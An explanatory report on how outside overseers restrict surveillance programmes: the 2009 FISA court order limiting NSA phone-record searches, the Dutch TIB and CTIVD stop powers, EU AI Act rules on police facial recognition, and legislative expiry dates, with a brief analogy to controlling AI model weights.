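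Justice Department lawyers learned how the list really worked at an NSA briefing on January 9, 2009, and notified the court six days later. The NSA tried to rebuild the list with only approved identifiers, but loaded the wrong list and shut the process down on January 24. Walton asked whether he should hold anyone in contempt. The department replied that criminal contempt requires a wilful violation, and that NSA staff had misunderstood the order.

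Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising they were in that database. The NSA changed its software so that analysts had to open the database deliberately, but two analysts then used another 280 unapproved numbers between December and January. In late February the government reported that a second automated tool, besides the alert list, had been running unapproved searches since 2006.

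### The order of March 2

The Justice Department urged Walton to leave the programme's authority unchanged. It pointed to the NSA's repairs and to 275 reports that the agency had produced from the records. Walton was not persuaded. The NSA had broken the search rules so often, he wrote, that this part of the system "has never functioned effectively". His order treated collecting the records and searching them separately:

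1. The companies continued to send records, and the NSA continued to store them.
2. Only a small team that maintained the data, and the people building and testing compliance tools, could open the database without further permission.
3. To search for intelligence, the government had to ask the court case by case, giving the number and the facts that made it suspicious.
4. If the government decided that immediate access was necessary to protect against an imminent threat to human life, it could search first. By 5 p.m. on the next business day, it had to tell the court which number it had used, why the number met the standard and what the threat was.
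5. These limits would last until the government restored the court's confidence that it could and would follow the rules.

From March, the NSA needed the court's approval to search the phone records, whereas before it could search unless the court objected. This gave the agency a strong reason to finish its review and fix the problems it found.

The court had more practical control over collection than over searching. The companies handed over records because the court ordered them to, so the court could stop them. That spring it excluded records of calls between foreign countries from an order, and the NSA stopped receiving them on May 29. But the NSA already held records on its own computers, much as a government might hold its own copy of a model's weights. Walton could forbid analysts to search those records, but he could not lock the analysts out and depended on the NSA to obey.

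### How the NSA regained access

Walton set four conditions. The FBI's director had to explain under oath what the records were worth to national security. The NSA had to finish a complete review of how it handled the records and disclose any new violations. An official had to swear that the technical fixes had passed testing, and the government had to propose safeguards.

The court added to these conditions as the review uncovered more problems. In June the NSA reported that analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to read search results in one of its databases without the required privacy protections. About 250 outside analysts had permission to use that database, and about 47 had opened folders containing the results. The court began requiring a weekly list of everything from the phone records that the NSA shared with other agencies. In February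 the Justice Department had proposed that government lawyers approve any new automated searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), issued in July, required the court's approval as well.

The Department of Justice (2009) told the court in the government's final report in August that the NSA had removed the digital certificates that gave automated tools access to its main phone-records database. New software blocked any search of the database that began from an unapproved number. The NSA had also appointed a full-time director of compliance.

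The department also had better evidence of the programme's value. In March, Walton had thought three preliminary FBI investigations did "not seem particularly significant". The department now cited 27 full investigations that the FBI had opened at least partly because of tips from the records. That figure doesn't measure how often the FBI found a terrorist. By the oversight board's later count, the records had revealed only one new suspect in the country.

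On September 3 the court stopped requiring its approval for each search, according to *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501* (Clapper, 2013). NSA officials again decided which numbers were suspicious enough to search. The government had asked to resume only manual searches, so the alert list did not return.

Less than three weeks later, a Justice Department lawyer told the court's staff about a new violation. An NSA analyst had emailed a summary of search results to a mailing list of 189 colleagues, only 53 of whom had the training required to receive it. The agency reminded staff of the rule on September 21 and again the next morning. That afternoon a second analyst sent results to the same list. Walton summoned officials to a hearing to consider changing or rescinding the authority. He wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance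 Court's *Order Regarding Further Compliance Incidents* (2009) that the court was "deeply troubled".

This time the NSA kept its access. It promised to limit such mailing lists to trained staff, and the court renewed the programme on October 30. In its *Supplemental Opinion and Order* (2009), issued the following week, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that promise and demanded more detail about searches on numbers that were no longer under suspicion. The milder response was reasonable, because the results came from authorised searches and apparently stayed inside the NSA. But the lapse also exposed a limit of the August report. The NSA had tested its repairs against the failures it already knew about, and software that blocks unapproved searches could not prevent staff from carelessly emailing search results.

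### The case for a partial restriction

Walton concluded that it would not be "prudent" to halt collection. Officials had repeatedly told the court that the programme was vital, and earlier judges had found it lawful as long as the NSA followed the rules.

It also made practical sense to treat collection differently, because analysts could postpone a search from April to September, but a record that nobody kept in April might be gone. The government argued that much of the database's value lay in old records, because a suspect might have changed phones by the time the NSA learned of that person. Halting collection would not have lost everything, however, because phone companies keep records for their own purposes.

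The Justice Department's most striking example of what phone records can do was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of September 11, 2001. Before the attacks, the NSA intercepted seven calls he made from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. It intercepted them overseas and did not capture the number he was calling from, so analysts assumed he was abroad. American phone records would have included that number. But the example doesn't prove that the NSA needed everyone's records. The department itself noted that the official commission on the attacks had pointed to a failure to share information about the safe house and its contact in San Diego.

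The emergency exception addressed the most serious objection to outside control, that people might die while an agency waits for permission. It also gave the government a limited override, because officials decided for themselves what counted as an imminent threat. Having to report by the next business day made the exception harder to abuse, as long as the NSA reported every use.

The option of a partial restriction can also make a revoker more willing to act. Walton's deference on security suggests that he would have left the programme alone if his only other choice had been to end it. Restricting searches carried much less risk, and a mistake would have been easier to repair. It also caused much less of the sudden disruption that, in the earlier illustrative calculation, could outweigh the benefit of an outside reviewer.

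But the order did little for anyone who objected to the collection itself. The NSA continued to receive records about people who were not suspected of anything, and it kept everything it needed to resume normal searching.

### What the court could not check

Walton acknowledged that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme. The court learned of the 2009 violations from the government's own notices and reports. Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later argued that this was a good sign, because some of the existing oversight processes had "operated as designed and uncovered these matters". His argument has some merit, since the Justice Department reported the alert list within a week of learning about it, even though the NSA could have lost the whole programme as a result.

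The department's lawyers worked outside the NSA and had to answer to the judge. But they could report only what they knew, and they discovered the problem after more than two and a half years of daily violations. A court that relies on such reports also has to be careful about punishment, because staff might admit less if every admission led to contempt proceedings. In March, Walton restricted the agency but punished no individual.

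The court had no engineers of its own to inspect the NSA's systems, and the NSA admitted that in 2006 no single person had a complete technical understanding of how the phone-records system worked. Walton demanded sworn evidence of testing because a software fix had already failed in 2008, but that evidence came from the NSA itself.

Nobody argued against the government in court. Walton relied on earlier rulings that the programme was lawful, and the judges who made them had also heard only from the government. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme had no valid legal basis, according to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful* (2014). An opposing lawyer might have made that argument years earlier.

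The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 partly fixed this by requiring the court to name at least five outside experts who can argue for privacy or explain technology. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides that an appointment is not appropriate. The government still usually supplies the facts, and a dispute about whether an agency broke an existing rule may not raise a new legal question.

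The 2015 Act also reduced the court's secrecy. In 2009 the government told the intelligence and judiciary committees in Congress about the violations, but the public heard nothing for four years. The director of national intelligence must now review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable, which leaves the decision with the executive branch. In 2020 the court ruled in *In re Motion of ProPublica, Inc. for the Release of Court Records* that it had no jurisdiction to consider the news organisation's request for its records.

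In the largest change, Congress ended the programme's bulk collection, which made something like Walton's temporary rule permanent. NSA analysts could also no longer search everyone's records by mistake, because the agency did not have them.

Congress did not, however, give the court its own inspectors. The new programme also had a series of compliance incidents, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the NSA itself again disclosed the faulty records it deleted in 2018.

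## Dutch overseers who can order intelligence services to stop

In the Netherlands, an independent committee can look inside the intelligence services' computer systems, whereas the US surveillance court learned of violations mainly from the government whose programme it was judging. Since July 2024 the Dutch committee has also been able to order the services to stop certain activities and destroy the data, but by December 2025 it had never given such an order. A separate board, which approves surveillance in advance, turns down about four requests a week.

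### The TIB and the CTIVD

The Netherlands has two intelligence services, the AIVD under the interior minister and the military MIVD under the defence minister. Each needs its minister's permission before it can hack a computer or tap a phone. The TIB (Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden), a board of one technical expert and two members who are current or former judges or have similar court experience, then decides whether that permission is lawful. It checks that the operation is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly targeted as possible, that no milder method would work, and that the paperwork is complete. If the TIB objects, the permission lapses automatically, as ministers confirmed in a written exchange with the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg*, 2026).

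Permission normally lasts three months. To continue, the service needs a new permission and a new ruling from the TIB, and some operations have been renewed every three months for years. The TIB can therefore end a running operation by refusing a renewal. In an emergency, the minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once, but it must promptly submit a written request. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service has to destroy everything it collected.

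The CTIVD (Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten) checks what the services do during and after an operation. It has direct access to their systems and relevant information, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. The CTIVD can also enter the services' premises and hire experts.

Under the main intelligence law, passed in 2017, the CTIVD's findings do not bind ministers. For example, it concluded that some of the services' cybersecurity partnerships with private companies were unlawful because they lacked a sufficient legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and in February 2025 the CTIVD took the matter to parliament. The services later promised new policy rules.

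### What the Temporary Act changed

The services said the 2017 law was too slow for investigating foreign hackers. Parliament responded with a Temporary Act, in force since July 1, 2024. The act covers investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, mainly Russia and China, and moves part of the oversight from before an operation to during it.

| Activity | Under the 2017 law | Under the Temporary Act |
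|---|---|---|
| Scouting a computer system before hacking it | Minister and TIB approve | Head of the service approves and notifies the CTIVD |
| Following a target to a new device, number or provider | Often needs a new approval | The existing approval covers it, and the service notifies the CTIVD |
| Technical risks of hacking | Service describes them in its request to the TIB | Looser rules for the request; the CTIVD monitors the risks during the operation |
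| Automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception | Minister and TIB approve | Minister alone approves, under CTIVD supervision |

Bulk interception means collecting large streams of communications, mostly from people the services are not investigating. Metadata is information about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, but not its content. The TIB still approves the interception, but it no longer approves the automated analysis.

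The act also covers large datasets that the services obtain in other ways, such as hacking, in any kind of investigation. They must destroy such a dataset after 18 months unless the minister extends the period for urgent national security reasons. The minister can grant any number of extensions, each lasting up to a year. By the third in a row, the CTIVD must consider whether to intervene. The act tightened the rules in one respect, since the services now need the TIB's approval to follow someone's phone traffic and location data in real time.

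In exchange for the relaxed checks, the CTIVD gained binding authority over the activities in the table and over extensions for large datasets. It can order the service to stop using the power, destroy the data, or both.

### From a finding to a stop

Staatsblad's *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (2024), the act's text in the official gazette, sets out the procedure:

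1. The CTIVD sends the minister a provisional finding that the activity is unlawful, with its reasons and the order it intends to give.
2. The minister has three days to respond.
3. The CTIVD then makes its final ruling, which is binding.
4. The minister must carry it out within three days and inform both houses of parliament about it.
5. The minister has two weeks to appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government.

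An appeal does not suspend the order, but the minister can also ask the court for interim relief within three days of the ruling. That request suspends the order, so the operation can continue until a judge decides. The judge must decide "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. The operation can continue for the rest of the appeal only if the judge agrees.

The suspension makes sense for an order to destroy data, because nobody can undo the destruction if the CTIVD turns out to be wrong. It is harder to justify for an order to stop collecting, because the service intrudes on more people while the order is suspended. The act suspends both kinds of order. A refusal by the TIB is not automatically suspended, so the service must wait, or stop if it was seeking a renewal.

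The Council of State hears these cases in private and can see the secret documents. It can appoint experts, add a technical specialist to the panel of judges, and replace an overseer's ruling with its own. It publishes its judgments without the secret parts.

The CTIVD cannot switch anything off itself and relies on the minister to carry out its order. But it can check the services' systems to see whether they have obeyed.

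### How often the overseers have said no

In 2025 the TIB ruled on 4,615 requests and refused 206, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% of 4,445 the year before, according to its annual report. The TIB attributed just over a quarter of the refused AIVD requests and about 15% of the refused MIVD requests to careless work, such as missing information. It refused more than half of all the rejected requests at least partly because the operation was out of proportion to its purpose or the service had not shown that it was proportionate.

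The services got approval for nearly 70% of the refused requests after revising them, sometimes by narrowing the operation. About 60 refusals remained, slightly more than one a week. Some concerned people or companies that were not suspected of being a threat but might have had information about someone who was. At the MIVD, the remaining refusals more often concerned renewals, so the TIB seems to have ended some surveillance already under way.

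The Temporary Act has produced far fewer cases. In 2025 the services made 70 requests to the TIB under it, and the TIB refused three, all from the MIVD. The defence minister appealed against one of these refusals, which concerned bulk interception. On May 9, 2025, the Council of State found that the TIB had misunderstood how much the minister's permission covered and how the service would reduce the data it collected. It annulled the refusal and told the TIB to decide again.

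That case is an example of the mistakes a less informed outsider can make, though a court corrected it. It is weak evidence of how often the TIB is wrong, because the minister chose which case to appeal.

The CTIVD issued no binding orders in the act's first 17 months. In a letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) called such an order a last resort and said that milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew the CTIVD had a "stick behind the door". This is plausible because a service has good reason to fix a problem quietly before an order reaches parliament. But the discussions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the services gave up anything they valued.

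The CTIVD had also had little time to use its full powers. It lacked office space and staff, including ten extra posts that the government had promised in 2022, and began supervising nearly all of the act's powers only in October 2025. These shortages also restricted the services, because the TIB would not assess requests under the act unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations. So the services could use several of their new powers only in a few trial cases, or not at all.

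The services have not used the new rule on automated analysis either. They disagree with the TIB and the CTIVD about how far the legal power to analyse metadata extends, and have agreed not to use the rule for now. In September 2025 the CTIVD also announced an inquiry into how the services use AI and automated data analysis. It wanted a general picture of the applications and their risks to citizens before deciding whether to investigate if the applications are legal. Even an overseer with direct access to the systems may need a separate inquiry to find out where a service uses AI. The EU's AI Act does not cover these uses, because it excludes national security.

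The TIB once helped an operation continue. A service had applied under the Temporary Act to renew an operation that had been running for years, and the TIB expected to refuse. The operation would have had to stop during an appeal. The TIB cited the international situation and suggested that the service apply under the 2017 law instead. The service did so, and the TIB immediately approved the new request while refusing the original.

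If the operation met the 2017 law's conditions, the TIB had no reason to let a legal dispute interrupt it. But a board that advises a service on how to avoid a stop is doing more than judging the service's request. The episode suggests that even a body with clear legal power to stop an operation will hesitate to interrupt one that has been running for a long time.

### The dispute over speed

Foreign hackers can quickly move to another server or account, and a service that has to wait for approval each time may lose track of them. Ministers repeated the complaint about delay in December 2025 in their first review of the Temporary Act, *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (Ministeries van BZK en Defensie, 2025). They wrote that the TIB had taken more than four weeks over a few requests, and that the power to add a target's new devices or numbers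 during an operation had made the services more effective. They proposed a legal deadline for the TIB's rulings.

The TIB decides about 96% of all requests within a week of the minister's permission. The TIB (2025) acknowledged in its letter to parliament that a few operations under the Temporary Act had taken longer, but attributed this partly to the new right of appeal. In its rulings, the TIB used to explain only what was wrong with a request. It now has to cover every legal point in case the Council of State reviews the ruling, which takes a lot of time for an organisation of 17 people.

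The TIB also questioned whether the faster procedure had achieved much. A service that wants to renew an operation must report what it has found so far. From these reports, the TIB could not see that hacking operations under the Temporary Act had produced the significant extra intelligence the services had expected. It had similar doubts about intercepting internet cables, which it considered a serious intrusion that produced little relevant intelligence. The ministers disagreed about cable interception but said secrecy prevented them from giving more details.

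Neither side has much evidence yet. Both accept that the services have used the act too little for a full assessment, and the ministers based their account of its benefits on interviews inside the services. The complaint about delay is strongest for steps where a target can escape within hours, and the act already lets the services take several of those without asking the TIB. It is a weaker argument against prior approval in general, since the services used the emergency procedure for only 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023.

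A deadline would also require a rule for when the TIB misses it. At present the operation cannot start or continue without a ruling. If permission took effect automatically after a missed deadline, the services would benefit whenever the TIB was short of staff.

### European requirements and other countries

Dutch law has to meet the standards of the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court ruled on an older British system in which a government minister authorised bulk interception. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but required a body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, to authorise the interception at the outset. It also required independent supervision during the interception and a review afterwards. The court found that the British system violated the rights to privacy and free expression, partly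 because no independent body had authorised the interception.

The judgment also requires that people who suspect interception have an effective remedy. The body that hears their complaints must be able to make binding decisions to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material. The CTIVD can order both under the Temporary Act, although the court did not say that every supervisor must have these powers.

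By the time of the judgment, Britain had replaced that system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister still issues the most intrusive warrants, but a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, has to approve them. In urgent cases a warrant can take effect before approval, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the commissioner can order the material collected under it to be destroyed. The minister can ask the head of the commissioners to reconsider another commissioner's refusal. The commissioners' organisation also inspects the agencies, so those who approve warrants can learn what happened afterwards.

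Germany created its Independent Control Council after its constitutional court struck down the rules for foreign surveillance in 2020. The council has a quasi-judicial arm of six former federal judges or prosecutors, which approves the foreign intelligence service's most important surveillance measures before they begin. A separate administrative arm inspects the service's work. If the government does not resolve an objection from the inspectors, the quasi-judicial arm can make the final decision. The council's authority mainly covers the foreign service's technical surveillance, whereas the Dutch bodies oversee both Dutch services.

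### The planned permanent law

The Temporary Act expires in the summer of 2028, four years after it took effect. The TIB expects a revised version of the 2017 law to replace it at about that time, and the coalition parties promised in their January 2026 agreement to speed up the revision. In June 2026 ministers were still considering basic parts of the new rules on data.

The government plans to merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body that approves operations, supervises them and handles complaints. Both overseers support the merger and argue that a single body could follow an operation from start to finish, but they insist that it needs binding powers. Some senators doubted that merging two bodies that sometimes disagree would strengthen oversight. A merged body would also have to judge operations it had approved, so the two overseers are studying how other countries separate those roles.

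Ministers also want a right of appeal against all of the TIB's rulings, not just those under the Temporary Act. Rijkaart, as interior minister, declined to introduce this right earlier in a separate bill because that might delay the main one. The CTIVD supports keeping appeals, but wants its own binding powers to cover the sharing of unexamined intercepted data with foreign services. At present it has five days to advise the minister before such data normally leaves the country, and the minister can ignore the advice.

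## Police use of facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act excludes national security, so the Dutch overseers get their powers from national law. The Act does cover the police, who need approval from a court or an independent authority to search for a face among people walking past a camera. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once.

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a series of numbers based on features such as the distance between the eyes. It compares them with numbers already on file and lists candidates with a similarity score for each, as Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains. A live search does this while people are in front of the camera. Police can also run the software later on recorded footage, under separate and looser rules in the Act.

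### Live searches

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may search for:

- a missing person, or a specific victim of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- someone connected with a specific and imminent threat to life, or with a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- someone suspected or convicted of a crime on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

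The European Commission's non-binding guidelines rule out a live search for a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. They also rule out scanning crowds without a particular person in mind.

A court or authority must authorise each use by the police. It must see objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit how long the search lasts, where it happens and whom it targets. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They cannot arrest anyone solely because the software found a match.

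In an urgent case, police can start using facial recognition before they are authorised, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. Recital 35 of the Act's preamble limits this to cases where getting authorisation beforehand is effectively and objectively impossible. The police must explain why they could not ask earlier.

### An urgent search, hour by hour

Suppose a country has passed a law that permits live searches on exactly the terms of Article 5. The following case is invented.

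- 14:00 on Saturday: A mother reports that a man has abducted her eight-year-old daughter. Police think he is taking her to one of three railway stations.
- 14:20: The police cannot reach the duty judge, and a train is about to leave. They load the girl's photograph and begin comparing it with every face that passes the stations' cameras.
- 15:05: The software flags a girl on a platform. An officer finds her and sees that she is someone else.
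- 16:00: The duty judge becomes available. Police must now apply "without undue delay", so they cannot wait until Sunday just because the 24 hours have not run out.
- 17:30: The police send their request.
- 21:00: The judge refuses it, because a witness has since seen the man driving out of the city and there is no longer a good reason to scan the stations. The police stop the search and delete its data and results.

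Police searched for six hours and forty minutes before the judge ruled. The Act required them to apply by 14:20 on Sunday, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge. Unless national law provided otherwise, the search could have run all weekend if the judge had taken until Tuesday to rule.

Deletion can also leave the police with some information. Recital 35 lets them keep material they lawfully acquired in another way, such as the stations' ordinary recordings, and the officer who stopped the wrong girl will remember her. The judge has no way to check the police computers. However, the police must report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems under the Act, and either authority could follow up.

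### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded footage for someone suspected or convicted of a crime.

| | Live search (Article 5) | Recorded footage (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| When police must ask | Beforehand, or within 24 hours if urgent | Beforehand or within 48 hours, urgent or not |
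| Exemption from authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts linked to the crime |
| After a refusal | Stop at once; delete the data, results and outputs | Stop at once; delete the personal data linked to the search |
| Start date | February 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 |

The exemption is large. Detectives can compare a picture of an unknown robber with their files without asking anyone's permission, and this is probably what police most often want the software for. Article 26(10) still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

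Article 26(10) does not apply yet. It is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July delayed the duties for law enforcement until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers biometric systems and describes a grace period for products already on the market. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities using those older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

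The amendment kept August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The ban on live searches therefore still applies, as do the supervisors' general powers, though for another year they will have few high-risk rules to enforce against police. Until then, searches of recorded footage fall mainly under national law and a 2016 EU directive on police data, which permits biometric processing only when strictly necessary.

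### Italy's prosecutors and other national choices

Under Article 5, police may use facial recognition on live video only if their country has passed a law that sets out the procedure and names the body that decides whether to allow each search. Italy had no such law in March 2026, when the digital rights group Hermes Center (2026) and other Italian organisations pointed out that Italian police could lawfully use facial recognition only on recordings.

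Italy has since passed such a law. Legislative Decree 160 took effect on September 30, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the country had begun using the technology live by October 1.

Italian politicians argued mostly about who should authorise the searches. A draft opinion in a parliamentary committee gave the job to the judge for preliminary investigations, who takes no side in a case. According to Cinelli (2026), in *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, the version that the committee approved said "competent magistrate", a term that in Italy includes public prosecutors. Opposition members walked out before the vote. Cristina Rossello, who drafted the opinion, denied that the change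 was a step backwards. Cimmarusti reported in *Real-time facial recognition* that ministers then specified that the prosecutor would authorise live searches.

Italian prosecutors are independent of the government, so a minister who wants a search to continue cannot simply order one to approve it. They already authorise wiretaps intended to prevent crimes. But a prosecutor wants to solve the case and may later have to win it in court, so approving the search comes close to deciding their own case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to such data. Italy responded by giving that decision to judges. The AI Act does not define "judicial authority", and the Estonian ruling concerned a different law, but the ruling is a good reason to doubt that a prosecutor's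 approval alone is enough.

The final decree seems to have added review by a judge. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) describes checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, introduced after the European Commission warned Italy about the draft. Accounts of the timing differ. Before the government published the text, Il Post reported that in urgent cases police would tell the prosecutor orally, apply for approval within 24 hours and stop if the prosecutor had not given it within another 24. Cavalli (2026), in *Ecco il decreto 160*, criticises a procedure that involves the prosecutor after 12 hours and the judge up to three days later. These may be different procedures, since the draft contained three separate biometric regimes, according to a submission to parliament published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), Italy's lower house.

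In the version Il Post described, the search ends if the prosecutor does not respond. That closes the gap in Article 5 and gives the police a reason to send the prosecutor a complete request quickly.

Italy also has its own rule for recorded footage, so it did not have to wait for Article 26(10). The text before ministers in August required police to ask a prosecutor for approval within 24 hours of switching the system on, while the Act will allow 48. According to Cimmarusti, if the prosecutor refused, police had to stop and delete the results "unless they constitute evidence of a criminal offence". That exception is worrying because police could run an unjustified search and keep the result if it proved useful.

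The German state of Hesse, which changed its police law in late 2024, chose to require a judge's order for live facial recognition searches. Police in Frankfurt began these searches around the main railway station in July 2025.

Hungary passed a law that allowed police to use facial recognition on people attending Pride events. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that legal experts consider this use illegal under the AI Act. Thirty-one organisations complained that the Commission's failure to respond was encouraging other governments to hesitate over the Act. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice, but that usually takes years. In Italy's case, it intervened before the government had adopted the decree, and a public warning was apparently enough to get changes.

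The lack of a national law has stopped at least one system. The Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium reported that police in Prague had used facial recognition at the city's airport since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025. The ban had applied for six months by then. No authority appears to have published a case of refusing a live search, though Italy's procedure has been in force only since September 30. A Commission spokesperson said in July that the ban would become enforceable during 2026, according to La Provincia Unica Tv's *Ue* (2026).

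### The Hamburg face database

An authorising judge reviews one search at a time. Under Article 74(8), either the data protection authority or another body with the same legal guarantees of independence must supervise a police AI system as a whole. This supervisor can demand documents, order corrections and, if those fail, restrict or prohibit the system.

In July 2017, rioters burned cars and looted shops during the G20 summit in Hamburg. Police gathered a huge amount of video and photographs from their own cameras, railway stations, the media and members of the public. Software extracted the faces, mostly of people who had simply been in the city that week. It stored a numerical template of each face in a database so that investigators could search all the footage for a suspect.

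The police considered the software necessary because officers could not realistically have watched everything. Johannes Caspar, the city's data protection commissioner, objected that the police were recording the faces of thousands of uninvolved people without a law specific enough to allow it. In December 2018 he ordered the police to delete the templates. Hamburg's interior ministry sued, and the police kept the database in the meantime.

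Hamburg's administrative court annulled the order in October 2019. German law let police process sensitive data when strictly necessary for their work. The court held that Caspar could order deletion only if he established that the police had broken data protection law. It found that he had mainly objected to the law itself as too vague. He asked for permission to appeal. In May 2020 the police deleted the database anyway, because they no longer needed it for their investigations.

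Caspar was independent, understood the system and had the legal power to order deletion, yet the police kept the templates until they had lost most of their value, as the NSA did with its phone records. The court's reasoning is defensible, because a regulator who can disregard a law for being too vague takes over part of the legislature's job. But the ruling left a general clause governing a technology that lawmakers had probably not considered when they wrote the clause.

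From December 2027, the AI Act would let a regulator in Caspar's position point to specific duties, such as getting authorisation for each search, rather than having to argue from general principles. The regulator still could not delete anything itself, and the police could still go to court. The Act also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage, though police in Hamburg's position would reply that they collected theirs for a particular investigation.

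Regulators and courts can also disagree about the same product. According to Biometric Update's *EU ban on high-risk AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved*, France's data protection authority, CNIL, examined police use of a video-analysis program. It found no live facial recognition by the interior ministry but issued six formal notices to municipal police. A court in Grenoble was harsher, finding that the software processed personal data disproportionately, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net said. Both relied on data protection law, not the AI Act.

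### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. An intelligence service can therefore scan a railway station for a suspected spy without an authorisation under Article 5, though national law may require one. If the police borrow the service's system to look for a murderer, the Act covers that search, because the system is no longer used exclusively for those purposes.

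Terrorism is the difficult case because it is both a crime and a threat to national security. Police searching for a bomber need authorisation, but an intelligence service looking for the same person through the same cameras may not. A government could be tempted to give the search to the body that faces fewer checks. Because intelligence work is secret, a market surveillance authority would struggle to notice this, let alone challenge it.

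Denmark and Ireland are also not bound by Article 5's procedure for live searches in the same way as the rest of the EU. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the Act's bans on biometric policing rest on the EU's data protection powers, while most of its other bans rest on the EU's powers over the internal market. Denmark has an opt-out from policing rules made under the data protection powers, and Ireland has a partial one.

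### Police and civil-liberties views

Governments that want the technology emphasise how narrow the permitted uses are. Italy's deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that the decree entrusts nothing automatic to AI. He added that police may compare faces only with a database built for the particular search, which they must delete when the authorisation expires. Police can fairly complain that the Act stops them from using a tool they already have. A force that knows a burglar's face and has cameras on every platform may not use them to search for the burglar live, because ordinary burglary is not on the Act's list of offences. For recorded footage, *L'intelligenza artificiale al servizio della sicurezza e la gestione del rischio* (Vanni, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), published by the Italian police forces' staff college, treats the application of data protection rules to police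 AI as itself a source of problems.

Many civil-liberties groups would rather have no exceptions. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a European network of digital rights organisations, tells campaigners that any country can ban live use entirely. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, warns that the exceptions may make it seem legitimate to search live for people who are not formally suspects but whom the police have merely "targeted", a word the essay calls vague. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, argues that ambiguous wording and weak controls in the Italian draft could make the European safeguards meaningless.

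Critics also point out that to search three stations within twenty minutes, police need suitable cameras and software in place beforehand. Once these are installed, officers control the machines, and only the authorisation rule prevents them from searching for anyone they like. The 24-hour exception is still worth having, because an abducted child could die while police wait for a judge. It would be safer if the system logged every search in a record that the supervisor could read and the police could not alter, which would expose any search for which nobody had requested authorisation.

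Critics also object to Italy's rules for events. At places with particular security needs, police may link pictures of people's faces to the names on their tickets before anyone has committed a crime, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*. They may run facial recognition on the pictures only after an offence. Collecting the pictures affects far more innocent people than searching for one suspect does. But the system should delete the data automatically after seven days, without anyone having to object, whereas the police in Hamburg kept their templates through a regulator's order and a lawsuit.

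## Legislatures, expiry dates and renewal votes

According to Il Post, Italy's procedure for urgent facial recognition searches ends a search if the prosecutor does not respond. A legislature can likewise make a whole programme expire by default if it puts an end date in the law that permits it.

An expiry date reduces the number of legislators needed to stop something the president wants to continue. If the law has no end date, opponents need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to repeal it over the president's veto. If the law expires, its supporters have to pass a bill to renew it. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can usually block a renewal. The table assumes that every member votes.

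| | Law with no end date | Law that expires |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if Congress does nothing | Access continues | Access ends |
| Who can end access against the president's wishes | 290 representatives and 67 senators, acting together | 218 representatives, or 41 senators |

An expiry date also puts the burden of producing evidence on the agency. In 2009 Judge Walton restricted the NSA's searches only after the government had told him about violations. A legislator can vote against renewal without showing that anyone broke a rule. The agency needs the vote, so it has to explain how it has used the power, though it still chooses much of what it reveals.

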